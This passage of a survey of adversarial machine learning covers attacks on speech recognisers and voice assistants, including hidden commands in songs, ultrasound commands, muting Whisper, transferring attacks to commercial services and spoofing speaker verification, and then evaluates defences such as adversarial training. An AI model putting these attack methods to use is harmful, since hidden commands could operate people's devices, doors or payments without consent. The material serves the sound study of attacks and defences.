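The perturbations were also fragile. Random noise destroyed the chosen transcript even when it was too weak to affect the recognition of ordinary speech. A perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder to withstand noise at −30 dB, and about 15 dB louder to withstand MP3 compression. None of the examples worked over the air, so Carlini and Wagner considered them a limited threat in practice.

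### Hiding a perturbation under louder sounds

Loudness is a poor guide to whether people will hear a sound, because a loud sound can hide a quieter one that is close to it in pitch and time. This effect is called psychoacoustic masking. MP3 files are small partly because the format discards sounds that masking would make inaudible. An attacker can use the same effect to add a perturbation where the recording's own sounds will mask it.

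Qin and colleagues first calculated a hearing threshold for every frequency at every moment of the recording. They then added a penalty to the search for each frequency at which the perturbation exceeded its threshold. Where the threshold is 50 dB, for example, a perturbation of 45 dB adds no penalty and one of 55 dB adds a penalty of 5. The perturbation can therefore be fairly strong under a loud vowel but has to be very weak in a pause.

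In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used hearing thresholds in a targeted attack on Kaldi. They first worked out which parts of the recording best fitted the sounds of the target sentence. This step alone reduced the word error rate against the target from 64% to 36% at one setting, and also made the perturbation less audible.

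The headline success rate of 98% is for speech recordings, with the perturbation allowed to exceed the thresholds by up to 40 dB. The attack still succeeded at least 91% of the time without this allowance when the search could run for up to 5,000 steps. All of these tests fed the audio directly into Kaldi.

Twenty-two people transcribed original and altered recordings, using headphones in a soundproofed room. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and none of them made out any of the hidden sentences that Kaldi would transcribe. Listeners could still hear a difference, however. In a second test, 27 people usually rated the sound quality of the originals above that of the altered versions, and rated altered versions made with hearing thresholds above those made without.

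Qin and colleagues got closer to inaudibility. Their targeted attack on Lingvo succeeded on all 1,000 recordings, again with direct input and with targets about as long as the original sentences. They recruited 80 people online and compared their examples with ones made by Carlini and Wagner's method:

| Question and answer | Unaltered | Qin and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
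| Does this clip contain any noise? Yes | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Is this clip identical to the original? Yes | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Which sounds more natural, this clip or the original? This clip | – | 34% | 18% |

The last row would be at 50% if people could hear no difference, so careful listeners could still pick out the masked examples slightly better than chance. But they could do this only by comparing two versions, and the victim of an attack would hear just one. When people heard a single clip, the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant.

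### What a room does to a perturbation

A microphone picks up the sound from a loudspeaker together with its echoes from walls, furniture and people. These echoes can cancel a perturbation. At 16,000 values per second, an echo that travels about two centimetres further than the direct sound arrives one value late. If this echo is 80% as strong as the direct sound, a perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 shrinks to ±0.02, because each value is added to the echo of the previous one, which has the opposite sign. If the pattern changes sign half as often (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1), it reaches 0.18. Moving the microphone changes the delay and therefore which patterns the echo weakens.

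The loudspeaker and microphone also remove some frequencies and add noise. The attacker doesn't know exactly when the recogniser will start a new frame, so the perturbation may line up differently with the frames than it did in the calculation.

Researchers deal with this by simulating many rooms and searching for a perturbation that works on average across them, the same approach Athalye and colleagues took with printed objects. Each room has an impulse response, a list of numbers giving the strength and delay of every echo, which the program applies to the audio before passing it to the recogniser.

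Qin and colleagues designed adversarial examples for Lingvo using 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others. These examples produced the exact target sentence 63% to 65% of the time, while Lingvo correctly transcribed ordinary speech in the same rooms 31% of the time. Their masked examples and those made by Carlini and Wagner's method, which were not designed for rooms, never worked in the simulated rooms.

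However, these perturbations were easy to hear. Listeners reported noise in all of the room-proof examples, compared with 6% of the unaltered clips. With masking added, they still reported noise in 83%, and the success rate fell to 50%. The researchers could add masking to only 81% of the examples without losing their resistance to echoes. They acknowledge that even the room-proof examples did not fully work through a real loudspeaker.

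### Playing the attacks aloud

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, got a targeted attack on DeepSpeech to work over the air. They altered two four-second music clips so that DeepSpeech transcribed them as "hello world", "open the door" or "ok google". In searching for the perturbation, they used 615 impulse responses from real places, added random noise, and kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, a range that ordinary equipment reproduces well.

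For all six combinations of clip and phrase, the researchers found a version that worked ten times out of ten from a loudspeaker half a metre away, and also when they broadcast it to a nearby FM radio. But they found these versions by testing about 500 candidates for each combination in the same quiet room, which a real attacker may not be able to do. The phrases were also much shorter than the sentences in the 2018 attack on DeepSpeech.

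The perturbations were loud. Yakura and Sakuma report the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the original with that of the perturbation, so a higher number means a quieter perturbation. The ratio ranged from 13.4 dB, where the perturbation had about a fifth of the music's amplitude, down to 0.2 dB, where it was about as loud as the music. Simulated echoes helped limit the loudness, and without them the perturbation needed for "hello world" was louder than the music.

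Twenty-five people listened to each of the six versions. Between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, and some compared it to a bad phone line or birds in the background. Nobody made out the hidden phrase. Even with a list of eight phrases to choose from, at most two of the 25 picked the right one.

In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) tested targeted attacks on Kaldi over longer distances and in several real rooms. They designed the examples for randomly generated rooms, without information about the real ones. In a laboratory where they could adjust the echoes, at most five of 20 examples produced the exact target when the sound took 0.42 seconds to fade by 60 dB, and at most two did when it took 0.65 seconds. Using hearing thresholds made the perturbation quieter but reduced successes at 0.42 seconds to between zero and two.

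In a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, one or two of 20 examples worked fully. When furniture or a wall stood between the loudspeaker and the microphone, the only success was in the office, where the loudspeaker was outside an open door. These rates are low, but an attacker who can prepare many examples needs only one that works.

Schönherr and colleagues conclude that knowing the room doesn't help the attacker, because examples tailored to it had higher word error rates against the target. But across speech, music and birdsong, the tailored and untailored approaches each produced six fully successful examples out of 60.

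Over-the-air attacks on newer recognisers are still difficult. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, made a targeted attack on Wav2Vec2, a recogniser from 2020, and played it from a portable loudspeaker to a laptop. The search used more than 700 simulated rooms. He then left out one part of the simulation at a time, and played each resulting example ten times:

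| Simulation | Exact target | Word error rate against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40% | 9% |
| No loudspeaker or microphone effects | 20% | 20% |
| No shifts in timing | 10% | 24% |
| No rooms | 0% | 87% |

With only ten plays per row, the differences between the first three rows are uncertain, but the attack clearly depended on simulating rooms. All four examples included a penalty for exceeding the hearing thresholds. Without this penalty, the full simulation never produced the exact target. This surprised Protopopov, who had expected masking to weaken the attack. Part of the reason may be that the search took 11.5 hours with the penalty and one hour without it.

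Protopopov reports no formal listening test, but says the perturbation still sounded like noise. Making it quieter would have taken exponentially more computing. He doesn't consider earlier over-the-air attacks truly imperceptible either. These include the attack in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023), which also combines masking with simulated rooms.

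### Attacks on Whisper

OpenAI trained Whisper on hundreds of thousands of hours of varied speech, and it copes unusually well with background noise. It is much less resistant to calculated noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, ran both kinds of attack on it, using recordings of audiobooks. The non-targeted attack was projected gradient descent with a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, so the perturbation had a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. The targeted attack tried to make Whisper write "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The results for the multilingual versions, from smallest to largest, were:

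| Version | WER, unaltered | WER, white noise as loud as the speech | WER, non-targeted attack | Targeted success | Signal-to-noise ratio of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 82% | 36.6 dB |
| Base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 76% | 35.1 dB |
| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 53% | 32.0 dB |
| Medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 65% | 29.5 dB |
| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 82% | 26.6 dB |

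In every version, the adversarial perturbation did slightly more damage than white noise with 100 times its amplitude. The non-targeted attack did less damage to larger versions. The targeted attack still worked on most recordings, but it needed a perturbation about three times as strong for the largest version as for the smallest. On the medium version, the targeted attack took about 25 minutes per recording, compared with two minutes for the non-targeted attack.

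The targeted figures are rough because they come from only 17 recordings. Olivier and Raj say that they counted a success only if the ratio was above 30 dB, which doesn't fit the averages below 30 dB for the two largest versions. They added the perturbations to audio files but didn't play them aloud, and they used the ratio, not listening tests, to judge how noticeable the perturbations were.

They found a way to spoil transcripts in less common languages that takes less computation. Multilingual versions of Whisper first detect the language of the audio, using an ordinary classifier. A targeted attack on this step, at 45 dB and with only 30 steps, made Whisper treat Armenian or Lithuanian as another language. The word error rate rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the two languages. The attack is targeted for the detector but non-targeted for the transcript,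 because the attacker chooses which wrong language is detected but not which wrong words are transcribed.

### A short sound that silences Whisper

Whisper ends a transcript by producing a special end marker. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, searched for a sound that would make Whisper produce this marker first, so that the transcript would be empty. The attack is targeted, but it is much simpler than forcing a chosen sentence because it only has to control the first symbol.

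Raina and colleagues used one set of recordings to compute a 0.64-second sound for each of eight versions of Whisper, from tiny to medium. They then placed each sound before the speech in new recordings, instead of on top of it. Whisper produced no transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of these recordings, while random noise of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even then the transcripts omitted more than 40% of the words on average.

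The same sounds worked on at least 92% of recordings from talks, television and volunteers reading aloud. They were less reliable when Whisper was translating. The sound computed for the medium version silenced only 10.5% of translations from French and 50.7% from German. A sound computed for one version is also unlikely to work on another unless the attacker includes both in the search. An attacker therefore needs to know which version a service uses.

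Raina and colleagues joined the sound to the speech digitally. They call it imperceptible because it is short and quieter than typical speech, but they also expect it to sound like static. Someone could use it to get hateful speech past an automatic moderator, or to keep a private conversation from being transcribed. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Shen (2025) follows up with attacks that suppress only part of a transcript.

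### Two speakers at once

An attacker can also make a recogniser ignore one of two people talking at the same time. Fang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, mixed pairs of computer-generated commands, such as "open the door" and "play music", and searched for a perturbation that would leave only one command in the transcript. "Masking" here means that the recogniser misses a voice that people can still hear, the reverse of psychoacoustic masking.

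This targeted attack succeeded on all 90 pairs for each of four recognisers, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 32 dB. On one of them, Carlini and Wagner's method produced the same transcripts only 44% of the time, with a much louder perturbation. But the new method had an advantage in this comparison because its starting point already contained both commands, so it only had to suppress one, while the older method started with the unwanted command alone and had to create the other. Examples computed on one recogniser also worked on Whisper about 52% of the time. Fang and colleagues used the signal-to-noise ratio to judge audibility and did not report playing the examples aloud or testing them on listeners.

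Longer target sentences seem to distort the speaker's voice more. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (Dar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) made targeted examples for DeepSpeech from recordings of 109 people and tested whether software could still recognise the speakers. The software recognised all of them when the target was "open the door", but with a 19-word target, two systems recognised only 44% and 72%. A long hidden command might therefore fail on a device that also checks who is speaking, although these tests used only audio files.

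*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tries another way to make the perturbation less noticeable. It alters a model's internal description of the speech and generates new audio from it, so there is no separate layer of noise. The examples transferred between versions of Whisper, and a listening study suggested they sounded similar to clean speech. The paper calls for more extensive tests over the air.

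### Predicting what a speaker will say

Most of these attacks start from a complete recording, but someone who wants to disrupt live speech has to prepare the perturbation before hearing the words it will cover. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) predict those words with Llama 3, an open language model. Their program transcribes the first few seconds of speech and uses the model to continue the sentence. A small network then uses the audio and the predicted text to produce three seconds of perturbation, which takes 0.6 seconds on average.

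The attack is non-targeted, which suits live speech because the attacker doesn't have to turn unknown words into a particular sentence. In the strongest setting, it raised the word error rate of a version of Wav2Vec2 from 2% to 35.6%, about three times the rate under an earlier live attack that used only the sound. The signal-to-noise ratio was 20 dB, so the perturbation's amplitude was a tenth of the speech's, compared with a hundredth in Olivier and Raj's test at 40 dB.

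In some settings, the attack did better than projected gradient descent with access to the whole recording. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the language model's predictions. But an attacker with the whole recording could use any perturbation available to a live attacker, so the best attack with full access must be at least as strong. The comparison therefore also shows that their gradient search stopped well short of the most damaging perturbation within the limit. They simulated live speech with audiobook recordings, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work against a person talking in a room.

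## Speech: tests on commercial recognisers and voice assistants

Researchers have hidden commands in noise and music, and phones and smart speakers have obeyed them, though usually at short range and only on some attempts. An attacker without inside access to a recogniser can spoil its transcript much more easily than choose its words, because audio designed to produce a particular sentence on one recogniser rarely produces the same sentence on another.

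### Commands that sound like noise

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) attacked Google Now, Google's phone assistant at the time, without access to its recogniser. They reduced a spoken command to the kind of frequency measurements that recognisers use, then turned these back into sound. This removed details that people need to understand speech but the recogniser does not. They adjusted the settings until the phone recognised the command but they thought a listener would not understand it.

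They played three phrases to a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6 from about three metres away, with background noise, and paid people online to transcribe them:

| Phrase | Phones, normal | Phones, disguised | People, normal | People, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

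The disguise failed completely for "call 911". The researchers had thought the clip unintelligible, but they already knew the words, and American listeners may recognise that phrase from very little. Listeners could replay the clips of the other two commands and earned a bonus for correct answers, so a bystander who heard them once might understand even less. The phones stopped responding beyond 3.5 metres.

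Attackers with full access to a recogniser could disguise commands much better. On CMU Sphinx, an open system, a command that took 32 hours to compute worked in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away. Only one of 377 human transcriptions of such commands captured the meaning. These noise-like commands are not adversarial examples by Carlini and Wagner's standard.

### Commands hidden in songs

A command can be hidden in a song that people still hear as a song. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) computed such songs using Kaldi, an open speech recognition toolkit, and tested three phrases on two products from the Chinese company iFLYTEK. They sent audio files to its transcription service, iFLYREC, and played the songs aloud to its voice-typing app, iFLYTEK Input. "Open the door" and "good night" scored 100% on both. "Airplane mode on" scored 66% on the service and zero on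 the app. The scores are based on the number of correct words, so 66% probably means that the service recognised two of the three words, which is not enough for a working command.

The app also recognised "open the door" from a YouTube video played up to half a metre away, and from a song broadcast to an FM radio. The app only typed the words, so these tests don't show a device acting on them. In the versions made for loudspeakers, the perturbations were more than 80% as large in amplitude as the song. In a survey of 204 people, about 65% noticed something abnormal in these versions, and many blamed the loudspeaker or the radio. Nobody made out any of the hidden words.

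Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil’s Whisper*, attacked Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo, all of which carry out spoken commands. The makers of these products also sell speech recognition online, presumably using similar models. The researchers sent each online service about 1,500 queries, trained a small substitute model on the answers, and searched for a perturbation by alternating between this substitute and a larger Kaldi model. With the substitute, they got 98% of the commands to work, compared with 26% when they relied on transfer alone.

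The 98% means that 49 of 50 commands succeeded. The researchers tested ten commands on each of the four products and ten on an IBM recogniser, which received recordings of the played clips. A command counted as a success if at least one clip for it worked at least twice in up to 30 plays, so the 98% is not the success rate of a single play. By a stricter measure, 38 of the 50 commands worked in more than a third of plays.

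They also compared several ways of delivering eight commands, from 5 to 15 centimetres away:

| Audio | Successful plays | Listeners who recognised most of the command |
|---|---|---|
| Plain computer-generated speech | 80 of 80 | not tested |
| The same speech mixed into a song | 42 of 80 | 43% |
| Devil's Whisper | 46 of 80 | 0% |
| CommanderSong | 0 of 80 | not tested |

The perturbation therefore hid the command from people but made it less reliable than plain speech. However, 66% of listeners heard noise in the music, and 16% thought someone was talking. Some clips worked from further away, such as "Echo, turn off the light" (up to two metres) and "Hey Cortana, open the website" (up to 50 centimetres).

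Software updates can disable these clips. In January 2019, seven of them also worked on Apple's Siri, but by July they no longer did. Chen and colleagues then played Siri eight clips of ordinary speech mixed with music, and only one worked. They suspect that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech with music behind it.

### Why a chosen sentence rarely transfers

The CommanderSong clips failed on DeepSpeech as well as on the four assistants. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, reports that targeted examples are unlikely to transfer even between recognisers with the same design, settings, training data and random seed. Graphics processors introduce small, unpredictable differences during training, which are enough to give the two models different decision boundaries. The survey suggests that iFLYTEK was an exception because it had adapted the same public Kaldi model that the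 attackers used.

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. On DeepSpeech, no change had any effect, and transfer stayed at 0%. They therefore built a much simpler recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine and trained five copies of it in the same way. They altered recordings until one copy gave a chosen wrong digit with more than 99% confidence, then played them to the other four. They repeated this for each changed version:

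| Change to the recogniser | Share of targeted examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learns its own sound features instead of using a fixed formula | 60% |
| No recurrent layer (one that carries information from frame to frame) | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |
| Pictures of digits instead of sound | 19% |

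The form of the output made the largest difference. The unchanged recogniser labels every frame separately, so if another copy reads the first few frames of "cat" as "h", the attacker gets "hat". A long target sentence gives many chances for such errors, which an attacker who needs only one label for the whole recording avoids. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) similarly calls attacks on speech "very targeted" because so many transcripts are possible.

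Sound itself does not seem to be the obstacle to transfer, because attacks on pictures transferred less well than attacks on speech. But the researchers fed each picture into a system designed for audio, as one long row of pixels, so that result is weak evidence about normal image classifiers. The recogniser was also far too simple for a real product. The percentages indicate which parts matter, but they can't be used to predict how often an attack on a commercial service would succeed.

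Targeted transfer is possible. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes the earlier negative finding and reports that gradient-based attacks can transfer. *Watch What You Pretrain For* found targeted transfer between self-supervised recognisers, which learn from unlabelled speech before they learn to transcribe.

Attackers can also query the service they want to fool. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021), two earlier attacks of this kind on open recognisers took about 300,000 queries each, which would be expensive on a service that charges per request. Devil's Whisper needed far fewer because it used its queries to train a substitute model.

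### Spoiled transcripts and the protection of private speech

*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) called non-targeted adversarial audio "not very useful" because it can't issue a command. Researchers have since found it useful for keeping private speech from being transcribed, and it transfers well to commercial services.

An attack can transfer better if it concentrates on basic features of sound, which vary less between recognisers than the later stages of processing do. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, start with a normal targeted attack on the open recogniser DeepSpeech2 and add a penalty that makes the low-level features of the altered recording resemble those of someone speaking the target sentence. Adding the penalty to Carlini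 and Wagner's attack raised the success rate from 12.5% to 38.5% on Alibaba's service, from 26% to 62% on iFlytek's and from 29.5% to 60% on Whisper. The perturbation was no louder than before, so the gain must come from its shape.

However, these are non-targeted success rates. An attack counted as a success if more than half of the characters in the transcript were wrong, whether or not the target sentence appeared. The recordings also sounded poor, with an automatic quality score of 1.7 out of 5.

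Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, use a related method in AudioShield, a program meant to protect calls from mass transcription. It converts speech into a compact internal code, adds a perturbation to the code, and generates new speech from the result. The same perturbation works on any sentence, so the program doesn't need to know what the speaker will say. The researchers computed it on DeepSpeech2, with "open the door" as the target, and tested it on seven other recognisers. Success again meant that at least half of the characters were wrong:

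| Recogniser | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Google | 90.6% |
| Alibaba | 81.1% |
| iFlytek | 80.1% |
| Amazon | 77.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 85.4% |
| MooER (based on a language model) | 80.0% |
| Qwen-Audio (based on a language model) | 77.2% |

The four commercial services got only 3% to 4% of words wrong on unaltered speech. The recognisers based on language models offered no clear advantage. On iFlytek, the success rate varied with the target sentence, ranging from 56% to 82% across ten targets and averaging 70.6%. The researchers excluded recordings for which a service returned nothing, although an empty transcript would protect the speaker too.

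None of the five iFlytek transcripts in the paper contains the target phrase, "open the door". For instance, "one season, they might do well" was transcribed as "most of the time". A perturbation can evidently carry enough of the target's sound to mislead an unfamiliar recogniser without making it transcribe the target.

AudioShield also worked against voice assistants over the air, from 10 to 50 centimetres away. It succeeded in 28 of 30 tests on Siri, 22 of 30 on Google Assistant and 12 of 30 on Alexa. The researchers played each clip three times and kept the best result, so these figures overstate how often a single playing would work.

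The person on the other end of a call still has to understand the speech. Forty-nine listeners rated the quality of AudioShield's recordings at 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 for three older methods. The program adds a delay of about 0.4 seconds, and it spoiled 80% of the transcripts in a test over Zoom. An eavesdropper can still listen to the call, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that incoherent transcripts might prompt one to do so. AudioShield therefore suits people worried about the automatic transcription of thousands of calls better than someone under individual surveillance.

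An outsider could badly garble most short recordings on the commercial services tested in 2025. The current success rate for chosen sentences is harder to estimate, because the detailed results from Devil's Whisper date from 2019 and the Siri clips worked for only a few months. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites high success rates for a later attack that worked on commercial speech platforms without access to their internal responses, so a determined attacker can probably still make some platforms transcribe a chosen sentence.

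### Ultrasound and ordinary speech

An attacker can also send a silent command by exploiting the microphone. In DolphinAttack, which Chen and colleagues describe as effective on Siri, Google Now and Amazon Echo, the attacker varies the strength of an ultrasonic tone in step with a spoken command. If m is the command and ω sets the pitch of the tone, the sound is (1 + m) × cos(ωt), which people can't hear. A real microphone distorts its input slightly, and part of that distortion is proportional to the square of the sound:

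(1 + m)² × cos²(ωt) = ½ + m + ½m² + terms at ultrasonic frequencies

The term m is the original command, now at audible frequencies inside the device. The recogniser transcribes it correctly, so this is not an adversarial example. The remedy also differs, because a microphone that suppresses ultrasound stops the attack. Yuan and colleagues give the iPhone 6 Plus as an example of a phone with such a microphone. *SoK* lists a range of 1.5 metres for DolphinAttack and 110 metres for Light Commands, which uses a laser instead of sound.

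The simplest attack is to say the command aloud. In the Devil's Whisper comparison, plain speech worked all 80 times it was played. If a device obeys any voice, a perturbation helps only when the attacker expects someone to be listening, because otherwise a plain recording of "turn off the light" is easier to make and more reliable.

### Passing as another person

Speaker verification is meant to stop strangers from giving commands or using someone's bank account by phone. The system compares a new recording with an earlier one of the real user, and accepts the speaker if the similarity score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and an attacker's natural voice scores 0.3, a targeted perturbation has to raise the score by at least 0.3. A non-targeted perturbation only has to stop the system from recognising the true speaker, which could lock out a customer but would not let an intruder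 in.

Wang and colleagues studied only the targeted case. To make perturbations more likely to work when played aloud, they computed them through a neural network that imitates the loudspeaker, room and microphone. This raised success rates by 17.8 percentage points on average, and at least 33.5% of attempts still worked over the air. These tests used models whose gradients the researchers could compute, so they don't show how often a caller would get past a bank's system. The paper also cites QFA2SR, an attack that was effective against commercial services and voice assistants without querying them first.

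### What each kind of error could do

The harm from a false command depends on what the device will do without confirmation. The commands that worked in the Devil's Whisper tests included "Echo, open my door" and "Okay Google, navigate to my home". Yuan and colleagues hid a request for a credit card payment in a song, but tested it only on Kaldi. In a car, a false command could change the route or operate any function the maker has connected to voice control. Chen and colleagues point out that a radio broadcast could reach many drivers who use their phones for navigation.

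An attacker can improve the chance of success by repeating a clip. If the clip works a third of the time and each play is independent, five plays give an 87% chance that it works at least once. Failed plays may do nothing, and a song can contain the same command several times.

An attacker who wants to spoil a transcript usually has to succeed throughout the recording, and a user whose command fails can repeat it. But the delay would matter in an emergency, for example if a phone did not understand "call 911". Telephone calls are also particularly open to non-targeted attacks. When *SoK* appeared in 2020, the only attack shown to work over a telephone network while leaving the speech clear to people did not let the attacker choose the transcript.

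Corrupted transcripts could do more damage where nobody checks them against the recording. Abusive speech might get past automatic moderation, and a trader could hide a conversation from a bank's compliance checks. The same perturbation that protects a private call from surveillance would also work for these purposes. If the organisation keeps the audio, someone can still correct the transcript later.

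In dictation, however, the most dangerous errors may be small. Success in AudioShield's tests means that half the characters in a transcript are wrong, and a doctor would probably notice that many errors in a note. A missing "not" or a changed dose is easier to overlook when the note reads well. An attacker who wants to cause that particular mistake needs a targeted attack.

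## Tests of defences

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, has held up better under testing than any other practical defence. Even so, small perturbations make the best classifiers trained this way misclassify between about a fifth and two-fifths of the images they would otherwise get right, depending on the image collection. Many other defences seemed much stronger until someone designed an attack specifically for them. A mathematical guarantee can't fail in this way, but the best-known kind covers only perturbations far smaller than a sticker on a sign.

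### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues proposed in 2017, looks for parameters that keep the loss small even under the worst perturbation of each example:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximization is a non-targeted attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered images. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so the training program approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, and attacks the next batch with the updated network.

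Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, a study of speech recognition, work out what this does when the budget is small. For an L∞ budget, the inner maximum is approximately

loss(x, y) + ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Adversarial training therefore makes the network less sensitive to all of its inputs at once.

This also suggests why adversarial training makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose a pixel has an average brightness of 0.52 in pictures of one class and 0.48 in pictures of another. The pixel is weak but useful evidence of the class. An attacker who can change its brightness by up to 8/255, or 0.031, can push it past the midpoint of 0.50, making it evidence for the wrong class. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore such pixels, so it can't use them to classify unaltered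 pictures either.

### What it costs

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 adversarially trained networks. Where Bunzel found a published figure for exactly the same architecture, the robust version was less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The published figures come from different training recipes, so part of each gap may have other causes.

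Adversarial training also takes much longer than ordinary training. Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, which is about as much work as an ordinary training step, so ten attack steps can multiply the work by up to eleven. When Nafez and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper model on 30 hours of Polish speech, one pass through the data took 0.42 hours with ordinary training and 2.91 hours with adversarial training, a roughly sevenfold increase.

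Robust networks also seem to need far more training data. The leading CIFAR-10 network learned from 300 million synthetic images in addition to the dataset's 50,000 training images.

### The best scores

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth only queries the network. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly and all four attacks fail. The goal is non-targeted, but two of the gradient attacks target one wrong class after another.

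Salvatore and colleagues point out that measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

The table gives the best results by that measure. The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench itself and the ImageNet figures from a copy of its ranking on Ecosyste.ms:

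| Images | Budget (L∞) | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 94.78% without an attack and zero under attack. Mądry and colleagues' 2018 network scored 44.04% under attack, and accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has since risen by about 30 points.

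Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest entry in the ranking dated from 2024. The ranking also omits at least one strong result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang et al. (2024) trained a very large network on web-scale data and reported beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points. If that record was close to the 59.6% of the best earlier entry in the ranking, the network reached about 71%. Larger networks and more data help, but at that accuracy the network would still fail on more than a quarter of the images.

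### Defences that hid their gradients

Defensive distillation was an early defence that seemed to work and then failed. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, the temperature, before softmax. It then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and removes the division when the second network is used. With a temperature of 100, the second network's logits are then roughly 100 times as large as usual.

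The three road-sign logits from the first section, 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, give "stop" a probability of 78.6%. Multiplying them by 100 gives 400, 250 and 100, and the probability of "give way" falls to about 10⁻⁶⁵, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The probability of "stop" is then exactly 1, and the gradient of the loss on "stop" is zero, so an attacker who relies on this gradient has no direction to follow. But multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no label, so the adversarial examples still exist, even though the attacker can't use this gradient to find them.

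Defensive distillation was first reported to cut the success rate of attacks from about 95% to 0.5%. But Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the logits instead of the probabilities, succeeded against it every time.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found the same weakness in newer defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from a leading conference that year, and seven relied on hidden or misleading gradients. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They used a different remedy for each way of hiding the gradient:

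- **A step without a useful gradient.** A defence might round each pixel to the nearest tenth, so that a tiny change in the input has no effect. The attacker keeps the rounding when running the network, but ignores it when computing the gradient.
- **Randomness.** If the defence resizes each image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random sizes.
- **A long internal calculation.** If the defence repeatedly refines the image before classifying it, the gradient can vanish or explode along the way. The attacker replaces the calculation with a simpler one that has a similar result.

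*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and contain no optimisation loop. In their view, defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

Some doubtful entries were still accepted. One, MeanSparse, adds a filter to a leading adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.28%, compared with 73.71% without the filter. When testers replaced the filter's gradient with an approximation, the figure fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. The robust accuracy of another entry, a network based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers also used adversarial examples computed on the network it was built from. Four other published defences protected less than 2% of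 images.

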